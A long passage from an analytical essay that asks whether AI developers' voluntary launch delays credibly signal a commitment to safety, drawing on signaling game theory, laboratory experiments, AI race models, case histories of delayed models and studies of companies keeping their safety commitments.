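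Alder would get at most 1.5 by making the sacrifice and then rushing, but at least 2 by rushing without it. If Alder makes the sacrifice, Birch can therefore conclude that Alder will take care, and Birch's best reply is to take care too. Alder then gets 2.5, more than the 2 it gets when both rush. A sacrifice of less than 1 wouldn't convince Birch, because Alder could make it, rush, and still get more than 2 if Birch took care. Alder wouldn't sacrifice more than 2, because even if both took care, it would get less than if both rushed without the sacrifice.

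Here Alder can be sure of reassuring Birch only by making the sacrifice. If it doesn't, Birch can't rule out that Alder plans to rush and hopes Birch will be careful. Alder would get 3 that way, more than the 2.5 it can get by making the sacrifice. Both may still be careful without any sacrifice if each already expects the other to be, but Birch can't deduce that Alder will be careful.

If the sacrifice is smaller, having the option to make it can be enough to reassure Birch, even if Alder doesn't use it. Suppose the only available sacrifice is 1.2, so that making it and taking care pays 2.8. Alder could then always take care and make the sacrifice four times out of five. That would pay 3.04 on average if Birch responds to the absence of a sacrifice by taking care, and 2.24 if Birch responds by rushing. In each case, Alder would get less by rushing without a sacrifice, so Birch can rule out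 that plan. The same is true for any single amount between 1 and about 1.33, or if Alder can vary the amount finely. But rivals can rarely measure the cost of a delay so precisely, so a developer that wants to reassure them should probably expect to have to delay.

### When rushing is too tempting

If rushing against a careful rival is worth 5 instead of 3, Alder does better by rushing whatever Birch does. It gets 5 rather than 4 if Birch is careful, and 2 rather than 0 if Birch rushes. Alder's earlier sacrifice doesn't affect this comparison because it is gone either way. Birch knows that Alder will rush after a sacrifice of any size, so Birch rushes too.

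More generally, the sacrifice has to be larger than the amount by which rushing against a careful rival beats mutual rushing, and smaller than the 2 that mutual care adds. If rushing against a careful rival pays 3.5, the sacrifice must be between 1.5 and 2. If it pays 4, no sacrifice works. Whether a delay can reassure a rival therefore depends on how much a developer would gain by getting ahead of a careful rival. Someone who thinks the first company to build a far superior AI will dominate everyone else will put this payoff higher than someone who thinks a rushed system would endanger its own maker too.

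The payoff of 3 could also belong to a committed developer and the payoff of 5 to an imitator. The committed developer's payoff is lower because it counts the harm a rushed model does to others. An imitator that sacrificed 1.5 and then rushed would get 3.5 if Birch took care, more than the 2 it would get if both rushed. Only a sacrifice of more than 3 would discourage it, and a committed developer won't give up more than 2. Birch would therefore need to be more than two-thirds sure that Alder is committed before relying on the sacrifice. In the first worked example of a delay, the observer was only 56 percent sure.

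Any reward for delaying reduces the sacrifice. If Alder gives up 1.5 but gains 0.6 in publicity and goodwill, its net sacrifice is 0.9. Rushing afterward could then yield 2.1, slightly more than the 2 it was sure of, so Birch can't rule out that Alder will rush. Unlike burning money, delaying can also change the race, because a developer that has fallen six weeks behind may have more reason to rush than before.

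### When both developers can make a sacrifice

Alder had the advantage in choosing the testing standard only because Birch had nothing to burn. If Birch can respond by burning 1 itself, the same five steps work in Birch's favor, both developers adopt standard B, and Alder has wasted whatever it burned. As Ben-Porath and Dekel point out, the player who can signal last is the most powerful. Similarly, in Kohlberg and Mertens' example, if the partner can burn 2 after the first player gives up her certain 2, the first player does better to take the 2 and stop.

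When both sides can burn money at the same time, the outcome may be worse for everyone. Van Damme analyzes two firms that can each advertise before deciding whether to enter a market. The market is worth 1 to a firm that enters alone, but both firms lose if they share it. If advertising costs 0.4, each firm advertises with probability 0.6 in the only symmetric equilibrium consistent with forward induction. Exactly one firm advertises 48 percent of the time, and that firm takes the market. Otherwise, each firm decides at random whether to enter. On average, neither firm gains anything. Two developers that each delayed a launch to get their own testing standard adopted could waste money in the same way.

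A race should be easier, since both developers want mutual care. But Ben-Porath and Dekel give an example much like the race in which both players can burn money at the same time. Even after ruling out bad choices, both may still burn money and then fail to cooperate, because each may have thought that cooperation would follow only if it alone burned money.

This weakness affects only signals about future actions. A rival can answer a developer's plan with its own, but, as Ben-Porath and Dekel note, it has no reason to object to a fact the developer can't change. If Birch delays a launch a week after Alder does, Alder's delay becomes less useful for predicting Alder's actions but remains equally good evidence of Alder's priorities.

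### What happened in the laboratory

The theory assumes that people reason through several steps and expect others to do the same. Economists have tested this with students playing for small sums, with mixed results.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, let one player either take a guaranteed payoff or play a game like the choice of standard. The option changed how people played, but the researchers found only limited support for forward induction. They thought that offering the option to just one player also made that player's favorite outcome stand out. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2007), in *Forward induction and entry deterrence*, note in their review that an option affected play in the same way even when its payoff was too small to rule out any of the player's choices. The partner gave in in these cases despite having no simple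 reason to do so.

Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, tested money burning. Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016), in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*, describe the result as support for Ben-Porath and Dekel's prediction when subjects saw the game as a sequence of moves, but not when they saw it as a table of payoffs. The supportive result has another explanation, because moving first brought a similar advantage in a control treatment where the first player had nothing to burn and only picked between two identical games. Subjects burned money only about 6 percent of the time, which is close to the prediction that nobody needs to burn any, but is also what would happen if they saw no point in it.

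In *Loss Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, Cachon and Camerer (1996) studied how charging players a fee affects coordination. Their subjects at first settled on outcomes that were poor for everyone, but they coordinated on better ones when a fee turned the poor outcomes into losses. When the fee was optional, forward induction could explain the improvement, because anyone who chose to pay must have expected to earn the fee back. But play also improved when everyone had to pay, and paying a compulsory fee reveals nothing about a player's intentions. Subjects apparently expected others to avoid any choice that was certain to lose money. If developers think the same way, a delay that a government imposes on all of them might help them coordinate on care without revealing anything about any of them.

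Brandts and colleagues tested a case in which both sides could make a sacrifice. An incumbent firm decided whether to pay half the cost of entering a market in advance. A second firm saw this choice and decided whether to do so too, and then both chose at the same time whether to enter. A firm got 120 if it entered alone, 60 if it stayed out without paying in advance, 30 if it paid in advance and then stayed out, and 0 if both entered. Forward induction favors the second firm, which signals last. Over 25 rounds with 72 participants, however, the incumbent ended up alone in the market three times as often as the second firm. The experimenters think many participants believed that whoever moves first has the advantage. Payments in advance did influence later choices, though.

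Something similar may have happened in September 2026, when OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to give outside evaluators access, though neither company had delayed anything to cause this.

Blume and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to the race between AI developers. In it, 250 people each played 40 rounds with randomly changing partners. When both players cooperated, each earned 200 points more than if both had played it safe, but a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. Before each round, both players could send a message naming their planned action, at a price that varied between groups.

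| Price of a message, in points | How often players announced cooperation | How often players cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| No messages allowed | – | 42% |
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |

When a message was priced at 10 or 100, most players cooperated from the first round without buying one. At 300, a message cost more than a player could earn by cooperating, and cooperation was even rarer than in the group without messages. Having a message button therefore can't explain the result by itself.

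Ruling out bad choices predicts almost nothing here, because both players can pay for a message. Blume and colleagues explain the result with a stronger form of forward induction, which starts from what the players expect to happen. Suppose both expect to play it safe, and one of them unexpectedly pays for a message. That player must hope to earn more than the safe payoff, which is possible only through cooperation, so the other should cooperate too. The expectation that both will play it safe is therefore fragile. If both instead expect to cooperate without sending messages, that expectation is stable because neither can do better by paying.

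This is encouraging for developers that want to slow down together, but the game was easier than a race between AI companies. A player who chose the safe option gained nothing by persuading the other to cooperate, so even a message costing 10 points was believable. A developer that rushes, however, gains from a rival's caution (by 1 in the race above), so only a sacrifice larger than that gain is convincing. The stakes were also tiny, since the 200 points at issue in each round were worth 8 cents at 2,500 points to the dollar.

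### Mistakes and signs of weakness

Forward induction assumes that the player meant to make the sacrifice. Van Damme's *Stable Equilibria and Forward Induction* examines the role of mistakes in Kohlberg and Mertens' theory and argues that the theory doesn't fully capture the logic of forward induction. In the market entry paper, he describes a competing approach by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in which a player who sees something unexpected keeps its original beliefs. A rival that thinks this way wouldn't respond to a delay.

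Van Damme also doubts how much forward induction can achieve outside a narrow model. An unexpected sacrifice may have just one sensible explanation in a model that allows for only a few motives, but it would probably have many in a richer, more realistic one. Ben-Porath and Dekel mention a related observation by the economist Ariel Rubinstein that people often see burned money as unrelated to the game that follows.

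For AI developers, the most damaging alternative explanation for a delay is weakness. Suppose Birch believes a developer that chose to delay will take care, but one whose training run failed will rush to catch up. Birch should take care only if it is more than two-thirds sure that Alder chose the delay. In the earlier example where obstacles stopped half of all developers from launching, developers chose only 16 of the 66 delays, or 24 percent, so Birch would rush.

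A rival that thinks a delay means the developer is in trouble may bring its own launch forward to win customers permanently. Rivals may be better than the public at telling whether a delay is due to safety or trouble, since they train similar models and hire from the same small group of engineers, but they also have more to lose from believing a false explanation.

### Models of the AI race

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a recent model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. In the model, firms race to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, each spends a larger share on speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors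 should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

In this model, as in the race where rushing ahead has a payoff of 3, caution by one firm makes caution more attractive to the others, which is good news for a developer considering a delay. But the commitment has to cover future behavior, because a past delay doesn't bind anyone. The same model shows why firms might keep racing even when they expect the result to be worse than nothing. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

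*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) focuses on launch dates. Firms in the paper improve their models by developing them for longer, but each wants to launch first, so both launch earlier than would be best for society. For example, suppose that the first developer to launch earns $20 million for each week of testing, up to 20 weeks, and that the second earns $100 million whenever it launches. If both wait 20 weeks, each has an even chance of being first and earns $250 million on average. But a developer that launches a day early is certain to be first and earns almost $400 million. Its rival can then launch a day before that, and so on. They stop at 5 weeks, a quarter of the full testing time, because launching first then earns $100 million, the same as launching second.

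Now suppose Alder visibly binds itself to wait 20 weeks. Birch no longer has to hurry, so it launches just before Alder does and earns nearly $400 million. Birch's model gets almost 15 more weeks of testing, and Alder earns $100 million, the same as it would have earned in the race. The delay makes the market much safer and costs Alder nothing. A regulator might welcome the added safety but should learn little from the delay about Alder's priorities, since an imitator would have been just as willing to wait.

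Birch waits only if it believes Alder, because once Birch has decided on week 20, Alder could make almost $400 million by breaking its word and launching slightly earlier. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* finds that voluntary safety commitments can sustain cooperation when they are observable and credible. A mandatory waiting period does worse in the paper's model. Firms rush to announce their AI systems instead of rushing to release them, and because quality is fixed before the wait begins, customers get a worse product. A minimum quality standard avoids this problem and can produce the best outcome for society.

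Publishing the length of a delay lets outsiders measure what the developer gave up, but it also shows rivals exactly how long they can wait and still launch first.

### Why rivals distrust warnings

Developers often give a reason for a delay that, if true, should worry their rivals too. When OpenAI limited work on Astra in August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. A rival building a similar model would want to know whether that was true, but would also notice that OpenAI stood to gain if others became alarmed and slowed down.

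*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two AI labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a lab shares only the evidence that makes a danger look severe, the other has reason to distrust everything it shares. The labs can also fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which each requires too high a level of risk before it will act because it fears losing its place in the race. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce joint action.

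A delay can make a lab's warning of danger more believable, because a lab that only wanted to frighten its rivals into stopping would rather keep working itself. How much more believable depends on what the lab gives up. If it warns of danger and withholds a model from customers but lets its own staff use the model without restrictions, it could slow its rivals while giving up little itself.

According to the same paper, a warning is most credible when the rival will soon be able to verify the evidence itself. A company a few weeks behind OpenAI could soon run similar tests on its own model, so OpenAI would risk embarrassment by exaggerating. A company a year behind would have to take OpenAI's word for it. Leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so their warnings to each other should be fairly credible. Even so, a week after OpenAI announced the limits on Astra, Anthropic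 said it would not need to pause. It may have doubted the warning, or believed it but trusted its own safeguards.

### Would a pause show China that the US is serious?

The largest version of this argument concerns countries. Lifland thinks it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to "signal seriousness to China," and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

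Amodei had rejected a pause the day before, in the essay Lifland was responding to. He called a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He also expects great benefits from AI and believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. In that case, the US will eventually need China's agreement, and it makes sense to give up part of the lead to get it. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the US would probably be enough. If so, the lead allows the US to slow down without falling behind, and a pause that failed to persuade China would waste it. Amodei estimates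 that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month pause could use up at least half of the lead.

An American pause would be a large sacrifice, but as in the race between Alder and Birch, that matters only if rushing isn't too tempting. If Chinese leaders believe uncontrolled AI threatens them as much as anyone, they may prefer mutual caution to getting ahead, and a pause could convince them mutual caution is possible. If they believe the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others, they would use the pause to catch up and would expect the US to do the same in their place.

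Lifland's plan to resume if talks fail makes the second case less likely. China could gain only the progress it made before the US resumed, so rushing during the pause would be worth less than if the US had stopped for good. The plan works only if American officials can tell fairly quickly whether Chinese developers have slowed down. Otherwise the US may lose its lead before they react.

Chinese leaders would also have to decide why the US had paused. They might attribute the pause to the voter anger that marked the midterm elections, or suspect that research was continuing in secret. A delay by a single company is even harder for them to interpret. When Anthropic postponed its training run by six weeks in November, it continued its other research and its American rivals kept working. President Trump had also already spoken against slowing down. For Chinese leaders, the delay would have been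 poor evidence of what the US government was prepared to do.

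## Checking earlier delays against what the developers did next

Rivals and foreign governments have to guess from a recent delay how the developer will behave later, but with older delays they can check what the developer did next. If holding back a model reveals lasting priorities, developers that did so should have behaved differently afterward from developers that didn't.

A later decision can strengthen the evidence from a delay or cancel it. In the first worked example, a delay raised the probability that a developer is committed from 0.30 to 0.56. Suppose the developer later has to choose between keeping an expensive safety promise and launching on time. Assume also that committed developers keep such promises with probability 0.8 and imitators with probability 0.4. If the developer keeps the promise, the estimate rises to 0.72. If it breaks the promise, the estimate falls back to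 0.30, where it was before the delay.

### What would count as a correct prediction

Only three delays from before 2024 are well known enough to check: GPT-2 and GPT-4 at OpenAI, and the first Claude at Anthropic. That is too few to prove much. If delays predicted nothing and each of the two developers had an even chance of behaving well afterward, both would still behave well one time in four. A fair test also needs a comparison with developers that never delayed, because the whole industry may have become more or less careful over the same years.

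The people making the decisions also change. Dario Amodei helped lead the research behind GPT-2 at OpenAI, then left and co-founded Anthropic because of differences in vision and approach, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. The GPT-2 delay might therefore be as much evidence about Anthropic's priorities as about OpenAI's. OpenAI's ownership has also changed since 2019, when a nonprofit controlled it and it had almost nothing to sell. Since a deal with two state attorneys general in October 2025, it has been a for-profit company under a nonprofit. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven board members also sit on the company's board, according to the advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card*.

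Finally, the observer has to decide in advance what counts as success. Otherwise an admirer will pick the developer's best later decision and a critic will pick its worst. It seems reasonable to predict that a developer committed to safety will delay again when it has more to lose by waiting, and that it will follow its own written rules about when to stop, without loosening them once they start to constrain it. Anyone applying these predictions to old cases already knows the results, so a clean test would have to start with a recent delay, such as Anthropic's in November 2026.

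### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on November 5, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

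The delay lasted almost nine months and cost OpenAI very little, because the company had no product to sell. It drew a lot of attention, and some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get it. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that March, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. A developer that only pretended to prioritize safety could therefore have made the same decision to attract investors.

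In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original more than two months later.

OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3, the next model, and from June 2020 it sold access instead. It said this made misuse easier to stop and helped pay for research. A company that cared only about profit would also have favored this arrangement. A closer parallel came in July 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman postponed a model with downloadable weights for more safety tests, saying that nobody can take weights back once they are released. OpenAI released the model on August 5. The delay is consistent with the caution of 2019, but the model was free to download, so the delay did little to test the first prediction, which was about delays that have become more expensive.

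### GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on March 14, 2023. In the model's system card, a document about its risks and how the company tested for them, OpenAI wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. It said it did this partly to avoid setting off a race in which developers lower their safety standards.

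It is hard to tell how much of this was a delay. Any developer needs months to turn a newly trained model into a product, and some of the work that made GPT-4 safer also made it more useful. OpenAI also gave up little by waiting, because no rival had a comparable chatbot on the market and OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model on November 30. Microsoft, its main investor, began offering GPT-4 to some users of its Bing search engine on February 7, five weeks before the official launch.

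Rivals sped up during those months, though mainly because of ChatGPT. Google announced its Bard chatbot in February, and Anthropic launched Claude on the same day as GPT-4. OpenAI had asked forecasters how its launch plans would affect the race, and according to the system card, they expected a further six-month delay to slow it down. OpenAI launched without that delay. A committed developer could have decided that the extra six months weren't worth it, but the decision makes it harder to believe that concern about a race determined the date.

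Events over the next few years counted against the first prediction. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had compressed safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had days instead of the months they once had, and that one person who tested GPT-4 recalled some dangerous capabilities being discovered only after two months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That month it also loosened its written rules by adding a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its safety standards if a rival ships first. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an unsigned overview, notes this clause.

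Then, in August and September 2026, OpenAI slowed work on one model and cancelled another. An observer who had set a three-year deadline would have recorded a failure, but could have recorded a success by waiting until late 2026. The prediction should therefore include a deadline.

### The first Claude, 2022 to 2023

Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it didn't want to speed up the growth of AI capabilities, and that it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between it and other public models was smaller. It launched Claude publicly on March 14, 2023, most of a year after training.

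In hindsight, Anthropic lost a lot commercially by delaying. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, and Tech Newsday reports that Amodei thinks Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting. But hardly anyone in mid-2022, including OpenAI, expected a chatbot to become so popular, so Anthropic's managers probably expected a much smaller loss. Anthropic was also a young company with a small sales operation, so it may not have been able to launch widely that summer.

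On the other hand, Anthropic gained very little from the delay while it lasted. Few outsiders knew that Claude existed, so holding it back brought no headlines or goodwill from regulators. An imitator has little reason to make a sacrifice that few people can see. This makes the Claude delay the best evidence of the three, at least for the months before ChatGPT. Once ChatGPT came out on November 30, a comparable product was public and Anthropic's stated reason for waiting was much weaker, so the remaining 15 weeks look more like ordinary preparation.

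The delay doesn't seem to have slowed competition. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed to release ChatGPT partly because they heard rumors that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Rivals may react to a product they only suspect exists, and they can't find out that the developer is delaying its release if the developer doesn't tell anyone.

Anthropic stopped trailing its rivals in March 2024, when it launched Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than GPT-4 on most common tests. Critics thought this broke a promise. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic AI made the right call*, the investor Dustin Moskovitz said Amodei had committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier," and others had formed a similar impression from private conversations with senior staff, but nobody had quotations. Commenters also disagreed about whether Claude 3 had advanced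 the frontier. A regulator could hardly hold a company to a commitment this vague. Still, anyone who predicted in 2023 that Anthropic would keep waiting for others to move first would have been wrong within a year.

### The study that praised the Claude delay

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner published *Decoding Intentions*, a study for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They wanted to help policymakers show their own intentions in AI and judge other people's. They described four ways a signal can be costly.

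| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, after the decision | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover the money | Research into models that people can interpret |

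The three researchers classified the Claude delay as an installment cost. Anthropic had held its model back until another company released a similar one, giving up possible revenue to promote better industry norms. They compared this with OpenAI's publication of the GPT-4 system card, which exposed the model's faults to public criticism. Researchers found the card useful, but the three thought ChatGPT's release four months earlier had overshadowed it as a sign of caution. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* notes that the three researchers criticized the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that it may have triggered.

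Calling the delay an installment cost makes sense because Anthropic lost potential sales each month and could have stopped the losses at any time by launching. But the study doesn't estimate those losses. Without an estimate, or at least some idea of what Anthropic could have sold in 2022, readers can't tell whether an imitator would have accepted the same loss.

The signal's intended audience is also unclear. The public learned Anthropic's reasons in March 2023, when the delay was ending, and by then explaining them could only help the company. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. The Claude delay could be an unintentional signal. If Anthropic wasn't trying to impress anyone, the delay is better evidence of its priorities but weaker evidence that companies can use delays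 to communicate.

Toner sat on OpenAI's board, and Altman objected to the study. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reports that Altman told Toner in an email that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," Altman wrote. Toner said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024) that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

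The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, but he was back within days, and Toner left the board. The paper was at most part of the reason for the firing, since Toner said the four directors behind the decision had stopped believing Altman after years of similar behavior. The dispute matters for judging OpenAI's delays because Altman evidently thought an unfavorable comparison with Anthropic could hurt OpenAI with a regulator, so a reputation for caution was valuable to the company. Most of the directors who had oversight of GPT-4's launch were also gone eight months later, so the launch became a poorer guide to what OpenAI would do next.

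### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back another model in 2026, this time openly. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but decided not to release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organizations got access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

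Amazon offered Claude Mythos Preview to customers on an approved list. Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software came first, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). According to notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations, then replaced the preview with Mythos 5, still for a small group of vetted partners. Alongside Mythos 5, it launched Claude Fable 5, a public version with tighter safeguards, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*.

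Mythos 5 was already out when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it on June 12, so the public waited less than ten weeks after the April announcement. Amodei presumably counts his four months from the date the model was ready, and outsiders have no independent record of that date.

Unlike the first Claude, Mythos Preview brought Anthropic publicity from the first day, and *Behold Mythos!* describes months of headlines. Anthropic could also work with important customers during the delay and keep selling its other models. It would be useful to know whether Anthropic had enough chips to serve Mythos to everyone, since a shortage would have forced any developer to ration access. Selling a tool for breaking into other people's software also exposes a developer to lawsuits and government action, as events in June showed.

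But Anthropic acted before the government did, and no public incident had forced it to. It also had far more revenue at stake than in 2022. This counts as a success by the first prediction, even though Claude 3 counts as a failure. Four months after the announcement, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, so the organizations in Glasswing may have had only about four months to prepare before a rival had something comparable.

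### Anthropic's promise to pause

Six weeks before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models improved faster than its safety measures.

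| Version | Anthropic's position on stopping |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | It will not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It will delay if it has a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it doesn't |
| 3.1, April 2026 | It adds that it is free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate |
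| 3.4, July 2026 | It still cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), where the company called the policy a public commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued, much as it would in September, that if one company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the argument.

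In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, its main example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Governments had also done less than it had hoped. It would eventually need some security that no company could achieve alone, and the research organization RAND describes the highest standard as "currently not possible" for anyone.

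A committed developer might have these reasons. Anthropic could more easily have kept the promise and defined the missing safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. It wrote that this would undermine the spirit of the policy, and it accepted the bad press that came with changing the policy openly. It had also met the requirements for the previous level, introducing stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025.

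Even that success had a small exception. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and it launched the first model under the standard eight days later. Anthropic calls the revision minor, and its argument that few employees could steal a model is plausible. But the second prediction was that a committed developer wouldn't loosen its rules as they started to bind, and Anthropic did so twice in ten months. (The company had reserved the right to revise the policy from the start, although many people outside it, and some inside, took the pause as a firm commitment.)

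The remaining promise to delay applies mostly when a developer has little to lose by waiting. A developer with a significant lead can wait without losing many customers, and one whose competitors are all careful is less likely to be overtaken. Version 3.0 contains no promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, when a developer would have the most to lose by waiting and a delay would reveal the most about its priorities. Because the leading US developers are so close together, this may well be the usual situation.

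The weaker policy makes Anthropic's later delays better evidence of its safety priorities. If a written rule requires a delay, an imitator may comply just to avoid an embarrassing breach. Suppose a committed developer would delay with probability 0.6 with or without the rule, while an imitator would delay with probability 0.5 under the rule and 0.2 without it. If an observer initially assigns a probability of 0.30 to the developer being committed, a delay raises that to 0.34 under the rule and to 0.56 without it. To the extent that the policy did not require Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview or postpone training in November, those decisions are stronger evidence of commitment than they would have been in 2025.

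### How well companies keep their promises

The most careful count of kept promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the commitments. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

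The companies scored 53 percent on average, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. They did much better on some commitments than on others.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% |

The top score is partly an illusion, because companies that made no images or audio got the points automatically. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 84 percent. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Eleven got nothing for protecting weights, which is expensive and earns little praise. (The paper's results section gives the average for weights as 22.9 percent, but the company scores reported there fit only the 17 percent in its abstract.)

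OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with famous early delays, have the two highest scores, but the gaps are too small to support the idea that delays predict conduct. OpenAI satisfied 25 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, so one or two documents could reverse the order. All four founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose six members averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for everyone else. Size and membership therefore explain the scores at least as well as a history of delays.

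The scores also measure disclosure, so they may be too low for a company that keeps a promise, especially one about security, without publishing proof. They may also be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta got its point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

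Developers have been no better at keeping the difficult promises they've made since then. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set, and to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 hadn't published frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standard audits.

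In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that even the leaders in safety were retreating from earlier commitments while publicly calling for a pause. Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It kept first place even though it had dropped its promise to pause in February. The longer edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course. A history of delaying models made no visible difference to whether a developer kept its ban.

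A company can also change a promise without drawing attention to it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks with what the developers said they had changed. The developers did not mention 30 percent of the material changes, even in general terms. The figure rises to 64 percent when changes mentioned only in general terms are included. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its recent revisions, but its page lists none for version 3.0, the complete rewrite that removed the promise to pause. It did explain its reasons in a separate post.

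A delay has the advantage that nobody can revise it later. Anthropic didn't sell Claude in the summer of 2022, whatever it does next. But a delay doesn't commit the developer to anything in future, while a promise at least gives outsiders something to check.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest commitment together at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Judging by the 2024 scores, the companies will probably be quick to describe their controls. The audits will be a better test of their priorities, because they are more expensive and may reveal something the companies would rather not publish.

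## What voluntary standards revealed in other industries

Outsiders have only a few AI delays to learn from, but companies in other industries have taken on voluntary burdens for decades. Since the late 1980s, thousands of American factories have joined programs with stricter environmental standards than the law requires. Many of these factories must report their pollution to the government every year, so researchers can check whether they were cleaner than factories that did not join.

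### Better firms joining, or firms getting better

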